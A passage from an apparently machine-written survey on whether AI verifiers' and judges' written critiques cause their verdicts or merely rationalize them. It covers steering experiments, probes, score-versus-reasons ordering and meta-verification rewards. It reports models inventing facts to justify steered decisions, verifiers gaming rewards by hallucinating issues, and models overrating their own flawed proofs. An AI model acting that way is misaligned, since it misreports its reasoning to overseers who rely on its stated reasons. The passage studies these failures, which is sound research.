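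A language model sorted a random sample of 200 reversed answers and labeled 47 as confabulation. The most common result, with 108 answers, was a false premise and a conclusion that didn't follow. Another 40 had true premises but a conclusion that didn't follow. When the same model sorted the sample again, it gave the same label in 81.5% of cases. Incoherent reasoning became more common as the steering got stronger, so some of the 108 probably reflect damage to the steered model.

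In cases like the limes, the reasoning did not support the new answer, which Cox and colleagues take as evidence that steering does not work only by changing the reasoning. But they added the vector at every token, including those of the final answer, and acknowledge that it may have biased the choice of answer directly. The same problem affects steering at every blank line of a verification chain. Cox and colleagues also tested GPT-OSS 20B, a model trained to reason at length. On the history task, a probe predicted its answers in advance with an AUC above 0.9, yet steering along the probe's direction had almost no effect.

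Esakkiraja and colleagues did find that reasoning models' internal states predict and affect their decisions. Before the first word of reasoning, their probes predicted whether Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B would call a tool, with an AUC above 0.9 on two benchmarks. Their accuracy was lower about 5% of the way into the reasoning but recovered by the end. Steering the internal state at the strongest setting reversed 11% to 79% of decisions, depending on the model, benchmark and direction.

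The reasons the models gave depended on which way the researchers pushed them. On one benchmark, when the researchers pushed Qwen3-4B toward calling a tool, two language models agreed on how to classify its reasoning in 58 reversed decisions. In 53 of these, Qwen3-4B had invented a fact, a default value or a user's wish. In the other five, it had mentioned an obstacle and dismissed it with a weak reason. When the researchers pushed it away from calling a tool, 18 of 27 reversals came after unusually long hesitation, and none involved invented support. A model seems to have to invent a reason for an action that the prompt doesn't support, but it can nearly always find a reason to hold back.

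This matters for the bandage example. A verifier pushed to reject a faulty step has a real error to find, so the push can lead to an honest calculation, but a verifier pushed to reject a sound step may have to make an error up. The published examples of strictness steering all show mistakes being corrected. Critiques written when the strictness vector made the verifier reject correct solutions would be a better test of rationalization.

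Steering also worked better when the model wrote out its reasoning. On the same benchmark, it made Qwen3-4B call a tool in 62% of cases with reasoning and 29% without, and prevented a call in 49% with reasoning and 18% without. The text therefore seems to carry or amplify part of the effect, since removing it shouldn't weaken the steering if it didn't affect the decision. However, the researchers kept adding the vector while the model wrote, so a model that wrote more also received more steering in total.

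### Errors that a model corrects silently

A verdict can also be more accurate than the text before it. Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, planted arithmetic mistakes such as 3 + 4 = 6 in the reasoning of models that were solving math problems. In one case, the mistake led the reasoning to conclude $20, but the model's final answer was the correct $18. On school-level problems, three smaller versions of DeepSeek-R1 gave the right final answer after wrong reasoning in 55% to 78% of cases, and corrected the mistake in the reasoning itself in less than 6%.

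The models might have solved the problem again when they wrote the final answer. To test this, Phan and colleagues hid the question and left only the faulty reasoning, and the pattern persisted. They then averaged the activations in final answers that followed planted mistakes and subtracted the average for ordinary runs. Adding the resulting vector made models better at finding mistakes, and subtracting it made them worse.

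If step verifiers behave similarly, a critique could contain a miscalculation that the verifier never retracts and still end in a correct label. The critique would then be a poor account of how the verifier reached the label. But the behavior depended heavily on the planted text. When the models wrote their reasoning without interference, a correct answer followed a wrong conclusion in less than 2% of cases. This agrees with Macar and colleagues' warning that models treat inserted text differently from their own.

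### Easy questions and hard ones

How much the text matters may depend on how difficult the question is for the model. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, compared three ways of predicting a solver's final answer partway through its reasoning:

- A probe used the activations of all the tokens so far.
- A forced answer came from the solver itself, after the researchers cut off its reasoning.
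- A monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the reasoning so far and either named the answer the solver had settled on or replied that it couldn't tell.

The solvers were DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, two large open-weight models. The easier questions came from MMLU-Redux, which mostly tests recall, and the harder ones from GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

The researchers summarized the comparison as the difference between two slopes: how fast the probe's accuracy rises over the course of the reasoning, and how fast the monitor's does. Suppose, to take invented numbers, that the probe rises from 80% to 95% while the monitor rises from 25% to 95%. The slopes are 0.15 and 0.70, and the gap is 0.55. The model had mostly settled its answer at the start, and the text only gradually revealed it. If both rise from 30% to 90%, the gap is 0. The published gaps are averages over many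 points in the reasoning:

| Solver and questions | Probe against monitor | Forced answer against monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, easier | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, harder | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, easier | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, harder | 0.227 | 0.185 |

For DeepSeek-R1, the gap between activations and text almost vanished on the harder questions. The probe might have missed early answers to these questions because it was trained on the easier set, but forced answers, which need no training, gave the same result. GPT-OSS showed a smaller contrast between the easier and harder questions. Its text still lagged behind its activations on hard science questions, with a gap of 0.227.

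The gap also depends on the monitor, because a cautious one that often replies that it can't tell will lag behind the probe even if the text contains good clues. The figures therefore measure how much a reader learns late, not how much the reasoning contributed to the answer.

Model size made a similar difference. On the easier questions, the probe was accurate almost from the start for the full DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters. For a version with 1.5 billion, it began near chance and improved sharply only in the second half. A large verifier might reach its verdict on a step before writing the critique, while a small one works out its verdict on the same step as it writes. As verifiers improve, their critiques of routine algebra may explain less about their verdicts.

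The probe's early prediction can also change. When asked what a line of Python 3 code would print, DeepSeek-R1 at first favored the answer that was right for Python 2, and the probe's confidence in that answer reached 90%. At step 38 of its reasoning, the model considered the difference between the two versions, and both the text and the probe switched to another answer. But on a question about the phrase "New World Order", the probe was over 90% confident from the start and remained so while the model went through the four options three times.

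A hesitation in a critique, such as "wait", is a weak sign of a real check, because a model that has already settled on its answer can write one too. In 215 of 522 responses on the easier set, the probe's confidence started at 90% or more and never fell below that. Reconsiderations, sudden realizations or backtracking still appeared in 2.0% of the steps in these responses, compared with 4.5% in the others. The researchers also found that, within short stretches of reasoning, such remarks did not consistently come before or after shifts in the probe's confidence.

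Their work also shows how a probe can miss a leaning. Simple probes on the activations at a single token performed near chance, and only probes that pooled all the tokens so far succeeded. Zhou and colleagues found a signal at a single token, the blank line. If they had found nothing there, the leaning might still have existed, spread over the earlier text.

If difficulty has the same effect on step verifiers, the strictness study may have sampled the cases where critiques matter most. A verifier that reaches both verdicts in 16 attempts at the same step presumably finds that step hard. Most steps, like copying an equation or expanding a two-term bracket, are easier, and the verifier probably gives them the same label every time. To test whether the critiques of those easier steps are rationalizations, an experimenter could group steps by how often repeated checks agree. For each group, the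 experimenter could then use a probe at the blank line to measure how well the leaning predicts the verdict, and edit the critiques to see whether they can still change it.

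## Whether writing a critique first changes the verdict or its accuracy

A simpler test than probing or steering needs only the verifier's output, not its activations. An experimenter can compare the labels a verifier gives each step without writing a critique to the labels it gives after writing one. If writing first makes the verdicts more accurate, the critique seems to contribute to them. If it doesn't, the critique may have no effect on them, as we would expect if it were a rationalization.

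Both inferences are shaky. Suppose a verifier labels 1,000 steps each way, with these invented results:

| | Right after a critique | Wrong after a critique |
|---|---|---|
| Right without a critique | 780 | 20 |
| Wrong without a critique | 70 | 130 |

Writing raises accuracy from 80% to 85%. There are only two labels, so the verdict changed exactly where one attempt was right and the other wrong, in 70 + 20 = 90 cases. On the other 910 steps the verifier gave the same label either way, and the critique may have had no influence there. A clear average gain can therefore coexist with a critique that is idle nine times out of ten. The opposite can happen too. If writing had repaired 70 verdicts and spoiled another 70, accuracy would have stayed the same although 140 verdicts had changed. In general,

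gain in accuracy = (repaired − spoiled) / total

verdicts changed = (repaired + spoiled) / total

Researchers usually publish the gain, but the share of changed verdicts comes closer to showing whether the critique does anything.

An unchanged label doesn't prove that the critique had no effect, because a verifier may do the same check without writing it out. If the label does change, the cause may be the extra tokens rather than their meaning, as with the filler text described earlier. A model trained to write critiques also differs from one trained only to give labels, so a difference between their labels may not come from writing the critique first.

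### A verifier that writes against a classifier

Khalifa and colleagues compared ThinkPRM with DiscPRM, a classifier they had trained on the same base model. DiscPRM reads a solution once and returns its scores, while ThinkPRM can keep checking. The researchers made ThinkPRM recheck its work by adding phrases such as "Let's verify again". On 200 problems from OmniMath, an olympiad-level part of ProcessBench, ThinkPRM's F1 was then 15 points higher than DiscPRM's.

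When the verifiers were used to choose among candidate solutions, ThinkPRM's advantage was mainly on harder problems, both in levels 3 to 5 of MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and in a graduate-level physics set. This fits Boppana and colleagues' finding that a solver's text matches its internal answer more closely on hard questions than on easy ones. ThinkPRM also led by 8 points on the physics questions overall and by 4.5 on programming problems, although its training chains contained only math.

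These gaps can't be attributed to writing alone. DiscPRM was trained on about 90 times as many step labels, with a different method, and uses far less computation per solution. Any of these differences could account for part of the 15 points.

The base model also writes critiques without fine-tuning, but on the same 200 problems its score dropped once it had written more than 16,000 tokens. In a larger test with the 14-billion-parameter model, accurate chains were usually shorter than 3,000 tokens, while inaccurate ones clustered around 7,000 to 8,000. The model often repeated itself until it ran out of tokens, or solved the problem itself and never gave a label in the required form. Fine-tuning on 1,000 chains largely fixed these problems in most of the models and raised the smallest model's F1 by more than 70 points. Much of ThinkPRM's lead over an ordinary judge therefore comes from learning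 to finish a check.

Khalifa and colleagues also had the smallest ThinkPRM write four independent chains for each solution and averaged the scores, which raised accuracy on MATH-500 by more than five points. The four chains start from the same input, so they differ only because the verifier samples different words. If the input fixed the verdict, the four scores would be nearly identical and averaging would gain almost nothing. The sampled words must therefore affect some of the scores, but we can't tell from this result whether the stated objections or some other part of the text is responsible.

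### The same labels with and without a rationale

Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, came closer to isolating the effect of the written rationale. They fine-tuned two versions of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on the same step labels, from about 63,000 checked solutions. One version learned to give only a label for each step, and the other learned to write a rationale before each label.

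To avoid paying human annotators, the researchers had a 32-billion-parameter model check the solutions. They tried several procedures, from a single check of each solution to a vote among 16 checks, and trained two verifiers on each procedure's output. The table gives the F1 scores on ProcessBench.

| How the checking model produced the training labels | Labels only | Rationale before each label |
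|---|---|---|
| One check | 63.9 | 59.8 |
| One check with the known answer in view | 66.4 | 63.2 |
| Vote of 16 checks on the whole solution | 66.6 | 65.0 |
| The same vote, then a critique of the winning check | 66.9 | 63.7 |
| Vote of 16 checks on each step | 67.5 | 65.7 |

The version without rationales scored higher in all five pairs, by small margins of 1.6 to 4.1 points. Khalifa and colleagues saw shifts of 3 to 4 points from rewording a judge's instructions, so any one of these gaps could be due to incidental details of the set-up. The same result in all five pairs is harder to dismiss, and it doesn't support the idea that writing a rationale helps a verifier find errors.

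The rationales may still have affected the verdicts, since the scores would have stayed about the same if they had no effect. They may have caused the verifier to misjudge some steps. Alternatively, the version with rationales may have learned less about the labels, which make up only a small part of its training text. Rahman and colleagues also started from a model without training in long reasoning, unlike ThinkPRM's base models, so a stronger reasoner might have made better use of the room to write a rationale.

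The ranking of the two verifiers reversed when they supplied the reward for training a solver. Rahman and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to produce solutions that the verifier approved. The model's accuracy across six math benchmarks averaged 34.5% before this training, 44.1% after training with the label-only verifier, and 47.4% after training with the verifier that wrote rationales.

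Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to richer feedback from the rationales, but the solver never received them. Its reward for a properly formatted solution was 1 if the verifier's final verdict was "yes" and 0 if it was "no", so the rationales could have helped only by changing verdicts. Perhaps a solver in training drifts toward whatever mistakes its verifier accepts, and a verifier that writes out its checks is harder to exploit, even if it makes slightly more errors on a fixed set of solutions.

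The size of the advantage from rationales is uncertain. It was one problem on each of two sets from the AIME, a competition with 30 problems a year. Across these sets and MATH-500, the final results average 45.1% with rationales and 42.1% without. A separate comparison of the training runs on the same three benchmarks gives 41.1% with rationales and 34.0% without.

### Turning a judge's reasoning on and off

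When two verifiers are trained separately, any difference between them could come from their training rather than from writing a critique. The Qwen3 models avoid most of this problem because a user can switch their written reasoning on or off. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) tested three of these models as judges of whole answers. The judges picked the better of two responses from RewardBench, a benchmark of such pairs, and saw each pair in both orders. The prompts were the same in both modes. The table shows accuracy in percent, without reasoning and then with it.

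| Judge | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 64.0 → 83.0 | 44.5 → 46.6 | 47.8 → 48.1 | 51.5 → 70.3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 86.5 → 93.0 | 46.6 → 60.1 | 71.6 → 71.7 | 65.8 → 86.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 95.1 → 96.1 | 60.1 → 78.8 | 84.2 → 87.7 | 77.1 → 96.1 |

All three judges gained about 20 points on reasoning problems, the category closest to checking algebra. On safety, the two smaller judges gained almost nothing. A list of criteria in the prompt helped the 4-billion-parameter judge more on safety than reasoning did, raising its accuracy to 95.3% without any written reasoning.

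Jayarao and colleagues also tested whether extra computation alone explains the gain. They combined three direct verdicts on each pair from the largest judge, which tripled the computation but raised its accuracy on reasoning problems only from 77.1% to 77.8%. Written reasoning raised it to 96.1% with about two and a half times the computation of a single direct verdict. The judge evidently needs to do more computation between reading the answers and giving its verdict. Showing that it also needs the words of the reasoning would require a control that replaces them with filler text.

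Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Is Not Free*, ran the same kind of comparison on three benchmarks with Qwen3 judges of up to 8 billion parameters. Reasoning again helped mainly in math and coding, and its gains were small or negative on safety and factual knowledge. The researchers also measured how often a judge reached the same outcome with and without reasoning. Always choosing the better mode would improve accuracy only where the outcomes differed, and this possible improvement shrank as the judges grew, because large judges were already more accurate without reasoning.

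Zhang and colleagues then read individual cases and found that reasoning corrected verdicts when the judge had to check intermediate steps or reconcile several criteria. It was redundant when surface features already revealed the right choice, and it made correct verdicts wrong when the judge brought in irrelevant considerations. A step verifier makes a similar mistake when it rejects a correct result for using 2.8284 in place of √8, as in Zhou and colleagues' example.

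Strong judges may lose less consistency when they don't write an explanation first. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) measured the consistency of judges' verdicts with and without an explanation before each verdict. Dropping the explanation generally made the judges less consistent on easy comparisons. On hard ones, Qwen3-30B degraded by 52%, while a few of the best models, such as DeepSeek-V3, held steady or improved slightly.

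### When a quick verdict is better

Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *SLMJURY*, got a different result on math. They asked small judge models whether a student model's solution was correct, and allowed either ten tokens for a quick verdict or up to 8,192 tokens for a reasoned one. Thirteen judges could do both, and each gave 64,824 verdicts in each mode. Quick verdicts were more accurate for 8 of the 13 on math, while reasoned verdicts were more accurate for 8 of the 13 on general tasks. Reasoning raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy on WinoGrande, a set of pronoun puzzles, from 71.4% to 94.6%.

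The task probably explains the difference from the other studies. Laddha and colleagues gave every judge the reference answer, so judging a math solution mostly meant comparing two final answers. That takes little reasoning, whereas a step verifier normally has no reference and has to find the error itself.

The scoring also favored quick verdicts. A program decided whether each verdict was right by comparing the student's final answer with the reference. The solution from the start expands 3(x − 2) to 3x − 2, makes a second mistake and still arrives at the reference answer, x = 6, so the program counts "correct" as the right verdict on it. The prompt for quick verdicts told judges to look only at the final answer, while the other prompt asked them to reason step by step. A judge that followed the step-by-step prompt carefully, found the bad expansion and answered "incorrect" would be marked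 wrong.

The effect of reasoning depended on model size here as well. Averaged over all tasks, reasoning helped the smallest Qwen3 judge by 8.5 points, the 1.7-billion-parameter judge by 1.9 and the 4-billion-parameter judge by 0.3. The 8- and 14-billion-parameter judges did about 1.5 points better without it.

### Instructions and cues that act through the text

Laddha and colleagues also gave some of the judges personas, such as a strict or a lenient grader. The strict persona lowered Phi-4-mini's accuracy by 1.4 points when it gave quick verdicts and by 11.9 points when it reasoned first. The lenient persona lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy by 10.2 points on quick verdicts and by only 2.4 on reasoned ones. Reasoning first thus increased the persona's effect in one judge and reduced it in the other. Neither change would be likely if the reasoning only justified a verdict that the prompt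 had already fixed, although the two modes used different prompts, which could explain some of the difference.

Jayarao and colleagues planted cues like the ones described earlier, such as a sentence claiming that 90% of people preferred one of the answers. The 4-billion-parameter judge kept its verdict in 86.6% of cases without reasoning and 91.8% with it. When the planted sentence was irrelevant, such as a remark that one assistant volunteers at an animal shelter, the judge kept its verdict in 89.2% of cases without reasoning and 93.8% with it. Compared with an irrelevant sentence, the popularity claim therefore lowered the rate by only 2.6 points without reasoning and 2.0 points with it. This suggests that reasoning made the judge steadier in general but hardly changed its response to the cue itself.

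### Score first or reasons first

Some researchers keep the explanation and change only whether it comes before or after the verdict. *Towards Reliable Misinformation Mitigation* (2023) tested how well GPT-4 rates the truth of statements, using one prompt that asked for the score first and another that asked for the explanation first. The reasoning behind the second prompt was that a model that has already given a score will probably write an explanation to match it.

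Chen, Chu and Nakayama (2024), in *LLM as a Scorer*, tested whether GPT models give different scores when they write their reasons before the score. Several models scored 25 sets of machine-written dialogues with known kinds of flaws, such as repetition and contradiction. They scored each set ten times, from 1 (no issues) to 10 (severe problems). With one output format, a June 2023 version of GPT-4 gave an average score of 5.34 when it wrote its reasons first, 3.26 when it gave the score first, and 3.13 when it gave only a score.

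The last two numbers are close, as they should be, because reasons written after a score can't change it. GPT-4 listed similar problems in both orders but gave a milder score when the score came first. Part of the effect came from rules in the instructions that told the model to give more weight to the number of issues than to their impact, which is easier once the model has listed the issues. When Chen and colleagues removed these rules for one set of dialogues, the differences between the orders shrank.

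The effect was much smaller in a later version of GPT-4, which gave an average score of 7.54 with reasons first and 7.69 with the score first. The study didn't compare the scores with human ratings, so it shows that writing reasons first can make a judge harsher, but not that the harsher scores are more accurate.

Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026), in *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*, compared the two orders and found that their judge, OLMo2-32B, agreed better with human ratings when it gave the score before the explanation. The judge rated hundreds of thousands of short texts from 0 to 2, for instance on how fluent they were or whether they mentioned a given concept. They mention the finding in passing and don't report the size of the difference. They mainly wanted to save compute, and dropping the explanation cut each judgment from 150 tokens to about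 ten.

Deciding whether a sentence mentions carrots takes no working out, so a written analysis can add little and may mislead. Checking a line of algebra is different, at least for a verifier that can't do it without writing out the steps. Macocco and colleagues' finding also shows that a more accurate score need not come from the written explanation, because scores in their setting were more accurate when given before the explanation.

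### Flaws that a model detects but does not state

A model's verdict can be better than its critique because the model recognizes a flaw without putting it into words. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) investigated this at OpenAI in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, using models that wrote and criticized short summaries. They trained each model on several tasks together, including writing summaries, improving them, answering yes or no to whether a summary contained any flaw, and writing a critique that pointed to a flaw. Because the same model learned both to judge and to critique, whatever it could use to detect a flaw should, in principle, have been available when it wrote the critique.

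The researchers turned the yes-or-no answer into a score the same way Khalifa and colleagues later did for ThinkPRM. They also tested artificial tasks with a definite right answer, such as adding two six-digit numbers, where a valid critique named a wrong digit and gave its correct value.

Larger models wrote more helpful critiques, and people who could use the critiques found about 50% more flaws in summaries. But Saunders and colleagues found no clear trend of the models' critiques catching up with their ability to tell good answers from flawed ones. The researchers concluded that even large models may have relevant knowledge that they "cannot or do not articulate as critiques".

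Mukherjee and Sitaram's probes matched human labels much more often than the judges' own verdicts did, which suggests a further gap between a judge's activations and its verdict. Information in the activations can thus fail to affect the verdict, or affect it without appearing in the critique.

A step verifier may rationalize its verdict when it detects an error but doesn't identify it. In an invented example, a verifier labels 100 faulty steps without writing critiques first and rejects 80. It then writes a critique of each rejected step, and a mathematician finds that 60 of the critiques name the actual error. In the other 20 cases, the verifier has detected a problem that its critique doesn't identify. For instance, it might correctly reject 3x − 2 = 12 but complain that the solution skipped a step. That complaint is unlikely to be the reason for the verdict.

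The gap could also help explain why Rahman and colleagues' verifiers did worse with rationales. A verifier that must write first may fail to put an objection into words and so accept a step that it would otherwise have rejected. An experimenter could test this by collecting the faulty steps that the label-only version rejects and the version with rationales accepts, then reading the rationales. If most of them approve the step without redoing the calculation, the requirement to write probably kept the verifier from catching an error that it could otherwise detect. If they contain a new miscalculation, the written working is more likely to have caused the wrong verdict.

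## What training rewards, and audits of the stated reasons

Whether a verifier writes down the error it has detected depends partly on its training. Developers usually have labels to train against but seldom reference critiques. If two critiques of 3x − 2 = 12 both end in "incorrect", training on labels rewards them equally, even if one identifies the missing multiplication and the other criticizes the layout.

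### Keeping critiques whose labels are right

To train ThinkPRM, Khalifa and colleagues kept only the chains whose labels matched the human labels. They kept the data cheap by not comparing the critiques with human explanations, and they acknowledge in a footnote that "Spurious chains may still exist".

Suppose a model critiques the faulty line 100 times. In 60 critiques it finds the missing multiplication and rejects the step, in 15 it rejects the step for a fault that isn't there, and in 25 it accepts the step. Selecting the critiques whose verdicts match the human label removes the 25 and keeps the 75, so one in five of the critiques left for training gives a false reason. Approvals of sound steps can contain even less reasoning, because "This looks right" matches the human label even if the model checked nothing.

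Checking every label still works better than checking only the last one. Khalifa and colleagues tried a looser filter, which kept a chain if its final label matched the correctness of the solution's answer. It kept 128,000 chains, while the filter on all labels kept 65,000. They fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter model on each set and used it to guide a search for solutions to MATH-500 problems. The model trained on the larger set did substantially worse.

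The opening example, in which two mistakes cancel and give x = 6, shows one way the looser filter fails. The filter keeps a chain that approves every line and discards one that stops at the bad expansion and rejects it. The filter on all labels keeps the second chain and discards the first. But the experiment measured only how well the resulting verifiers guided the search, not whether their critiques were true.

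The majority vote that Rahman and colleagues used in place of human labels doesn't test the critiques either. From the 16 checks of a solution, the researchers randomly pick one whose labels all match the vote and train on its critiques, whatever they contain. When the researchers labeled 788 steps themselves, they agreed with the voted labels on 89% of steps and with the labels from a single check on 76%, but they didn't assess the critiques in this comparison.

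Another of their procedures probably puts rationalizations into the training data. A checking model that is given the known answer tends to mark flawed steps correct when the solution's final answer is right, and sound steps incorrect when it is wrong. Such a model might well approve the flawed step 3x − 2 = 12 because the solution ends at x = 6, then write a justification that doesn't mention the answer. A verifier trained on this text learns to justify verdicts that were reached for other reasons.

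### A reward for the score alone

Reinforcement learning can leave the same gap. In this kind of training, a model makes many attempts at a task, and the training procedure makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, used it to train a verifier at the company DeepSeek. Their verifier judges whole proofs, not single steps. It writes an analysis that lists any issues and then gives a score: 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for sound logic with minor errors or omissions, and 0 for a fatal flaw. Mathematicians scored the training proofs on the same scale. The reward was

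R = R_format × R_score, where R_score = 1 − |s′ − s|.

Here s′ is the verifier's score and s is the expert's. R_format is 1 if the output contains the required phrases and a score, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the expert gave a proof 0 because its third line divides by a quantity that may be zero. A verifier that overlooks the division, invents a gap in the fifth line and gives the proof 0 earns the full reward, 1 × (1 − 0) = 1. Shao and colleagues recognized that their verifier could earn full reward on a flawed proof while "hallucinating non-existent issues".

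### Meta-verification

Their remedy, meta-verification, uses a second model to judge the verifier's analysis. After the verifier's first round of training, experts rated its analyses 0, 0.5 or 1, according to whether the issues existed and justified the score. The researchers trained a meta-verifier to predict these ratings. They then trained the verifier with the reward

R_V = R_format × R_score × R_meta,

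where R_meta is the meta-verifier's rating of the analysis. The table applies both rewards to the proof with the illegitimate division. The ratings are illustrative.

| Verifier's score | Verifier's analysis | R_score | R_meta | Reward without meta-verification | Reward with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | finds the division | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | invents a gap in line five | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
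| 0.5 | finds the division but calls it minor | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 1 | finds nothing wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Because the reward factors multiply, a correct score can't make up for an invented reason. On held-out proofs, the average rating of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of its scores stayed the same.

The ratings behind this improvement came from the meta-verifier, and the verifier had been trained to get high ratings from that same model. Some of the improvement could therefore come from analyses that the meta-verifier rates higher but that are no better. New expert ratings would show how much, but Shao and colleagues don't report any for this comparison. The meta-verifier also writes a summary of problems before its rating, but its reward depends only on the format and on how close the rating comes to the expert's. It could therefore rate an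 analysis correctly for invented reasons, which is the same weakness that meta-verification addresses in the verifier.

If the verifier's scores had depended heavily on the issues it listed, one would expect more accurate lists to improve the scores, but score accuracy did not change. Perhaps the verifier could usually tell that a proof was flawed, and the training mainly improved its account of why. But average accuracy would also stay the same if the training corrected as many scores as it made wrong.

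Meta-verification also gave the researchers a stricter filter than ThinkPRM's. To label a new proof, they collected many independent analyses and ran several meta-verifications on each one that reported an issue. They gave the proof a low score only if enough of the analyses assigning that score passed meta-verification. If no analysis found a legitimate issue, they gave the proof a 1. They discarded the remaining cases or sent them to experts. In the last two rounds of training, these automatic labels replaced human ones, and quality checks showed that the labels agreed well with experts. The procedure doesn't meta-verify analyses that report no issues, so an analysis that approves a proof without really checking it can still count in the proof's favor.

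Shao and colleagues used a similar reward for the model that writes the proofs. When they asked it to write a proof and assess it in one response, it tended to call the proof correct even when the verifier could easily find flaws. They therefore weighted the proof's score at 0.76 and the accuracy and soundness of the model's assessment at 0.24. A proof that scores zero earns 0.24 if the model assesses it accurately and nothing if the model claims it is correct.

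All this makes the stated reasons more likely to be true, which helps anyone who uses them to repair a proof, but it doesn't establish that the reasons produced the score. A verifier that rejects 3x − 2 = 12 at a glance and then adds the correct objection would get the same reward as one that reaches its verdict by multiplying out the bracket. R_V doesn't depend on what the verdict would have been with a different critique. Meta-verification may even make rationalizations harder to notice, because it discourages invented issues, which would make a careful reader suspicious.

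### Right verdicts with wrong reasons

Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADVANCEDMATHBENCH*, measured how often models reject a bad proof for the wrong reason. Their verification test contains 888 model-written proofs of undergraduate and doctoral-level problems. Experts analyzed each proof in full and separated fatal errors from errors that a small correction would fix. Eleven models then judged whether each proof was valid and explained why.

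The researchers scored these judgments in two ways. The first score counted only the verdict, while the second also required the explanation and the location of the error to match the expert's analysis. Another model, gpt-oss-120b, checked for this match and agreed with human assessors 96.7% of the time. The last column of the table shows the drop from the first score to the second, divided by the first.

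| Judge of whole proofs | Invalid proofs rejected | Rejected with a matching reason | Rejections without a matching reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh setting) | 73.3% | 55.1% | 25% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 70.6% | 55.8% | 21% |
| GLM-5.2 | 66.9% | 51.5% | 23% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 49.0% | 39.1% | 20% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 38.7% | 32.0% | 17% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 37.9% | 35.0% | 8% |

Under the stricter scoring, the share of invalid proofs rejected fell by 12.3 points on average. Some of the differences between models may come from how strict each model is. GPT-5.5 also rejected 95 valid proofs, and in 94 of these it penalized harmless things such as conventional omissions or notation. A judge with this habit will also reject some flawed proofs over harmless details, and those verdicts will be right by luck. Claude Opus 4.8 rejected far fewer proofs but usually named the right error when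 it did.

The last column probably overstates the share of false reasons, since a judge may describe the right error incompletely or object to a real flaw that the expert thought minor. A step verifier that rejects exactly the faulty step should also be right by luck less often, because a single step has fewer places for an error than a whole proof. Scores on valid proofs barely changed under the stricter method, so the audit provides little evidence about approvals.

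Kong and colleagues also tested whether rewarding good reasons improves verdicts. They trained two copies of Intern-S2-Preview-35B, an open model, rewarding one for the verdict alone and the other for agreement with the expert's analysis. On 94 held-out proofs, scored by verdict only, the copy rewarded for verdicts rejected 67.3% of the invalid proofs, and the copy rewarded for analysis rejected 72.1%. Both accepted about 66% of the valid ones. The gap amounts to only a few proofs, so it is at most a hint that learning to state the right error helps a model detect it. Shao and colleagues saw no such gain.

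An audit can also examine how a judge seems to have reached its verdict. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had weaker judges decide whether a stronger model's answers to programming problems and visual logic puzzles were correct. Some judges also read the opinion of a critic, a model that agreed or disagreed with the answer. Claude Opus then checked what the judges had written for four modes of reasoning. The table's examples are invented and apply the modes to the algebra problem.

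| Mode | What the judge does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Does its own work | "3 times 2 is 6, so the left side should be 3x − 6." |
| Shortcut | Repeats a claim, or gives a verdict with no work | "The solution has expanded the bracket, so the step is correct." |
| Frame inheritance | Accepts the solver's assumptions and checks only within them | "Since 3(x − 2) is 3x − 2, the equation follows." |
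| Rationalization | Builds an explanation for a wrong verdict | "3 times 2 is 5, so 3x − 6 is wrong." |

On the programming problems, Qwen3.5-35B did its own work in 94% to 99% of its correct verdicts. With a critic, the rate fell from 67–82% to 16–31% for gpt-oss-20B and from 61–67% to 25–53% for Qwen3-4B. The critic made no significant difference to how well these two weaker judges classified the answers, so a reader could not detect the drop in written checking from their scores alone. Depending on the condition, the reviewer flagged 30% to 75% of Qwen3-4B's correct rejections as lucky, meaning that the judge rejected a wrong answer without doing the work that would justify it.

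When judges rejected correct answers, the reviewer found rationalization in 67% to 100% of cases. Elasky and colleagues use "rationalization" to mean a plausible argument that supports a wrong verdict, whether or not the verdict came first. In their typical example, a judge derives a slightly wrong rule and rejects a good answer because of it. If the rule did lead to the rejection, the reasoning was faithful but mistaken, like the critique of a verifier that miscalculates 3 × 2 as 5. A "lucky" rejection is also ambiguous, because the judge may have done the work in its activations without writing it out.

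The percentages are rough because a single model reviewed the transcripts, with no check against human reviewers, and it read only about 20 programming transcripts for each type of verdict. Elasky and colleagues therefore rely on large contrasts between conditions, such as gpt-oss-20B's drop.

### Rewarding dependence on the text

Training could instead reward a model when its answer depends on what it writes. Researchers have tried this with models that solve problems or choose actions, though apparently not with step verifiers.

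Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, first measured what happens without such a reward. They trained small solvers on 40 kinds of puzzles and math problems, with a reward for the right answer only. Their measure of dependence cuts the reasoning after each token and computes

CIR = (1/T) × Σ JS(p_k, p_T).

Here T is the length of the reasoning in tokens, and p_k is the probability of the model's final answer after the first k tokens. JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is 0 if the two probabilities are equal and 1 bit if one is 0 and the other is 1.

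For example, suppose a verifier's probability of its final label, "incorrect", is 0.10, 0.30, 0.45 and 1.00 after successive quarters of the critique. Averaging over these four points gives a CIR of about 0.40. If the probabilities are instead 0.97, 0.97, 0.97 and 1.00, the CIR is about 0.01, because the verdict hardly changes while the verifier writes.

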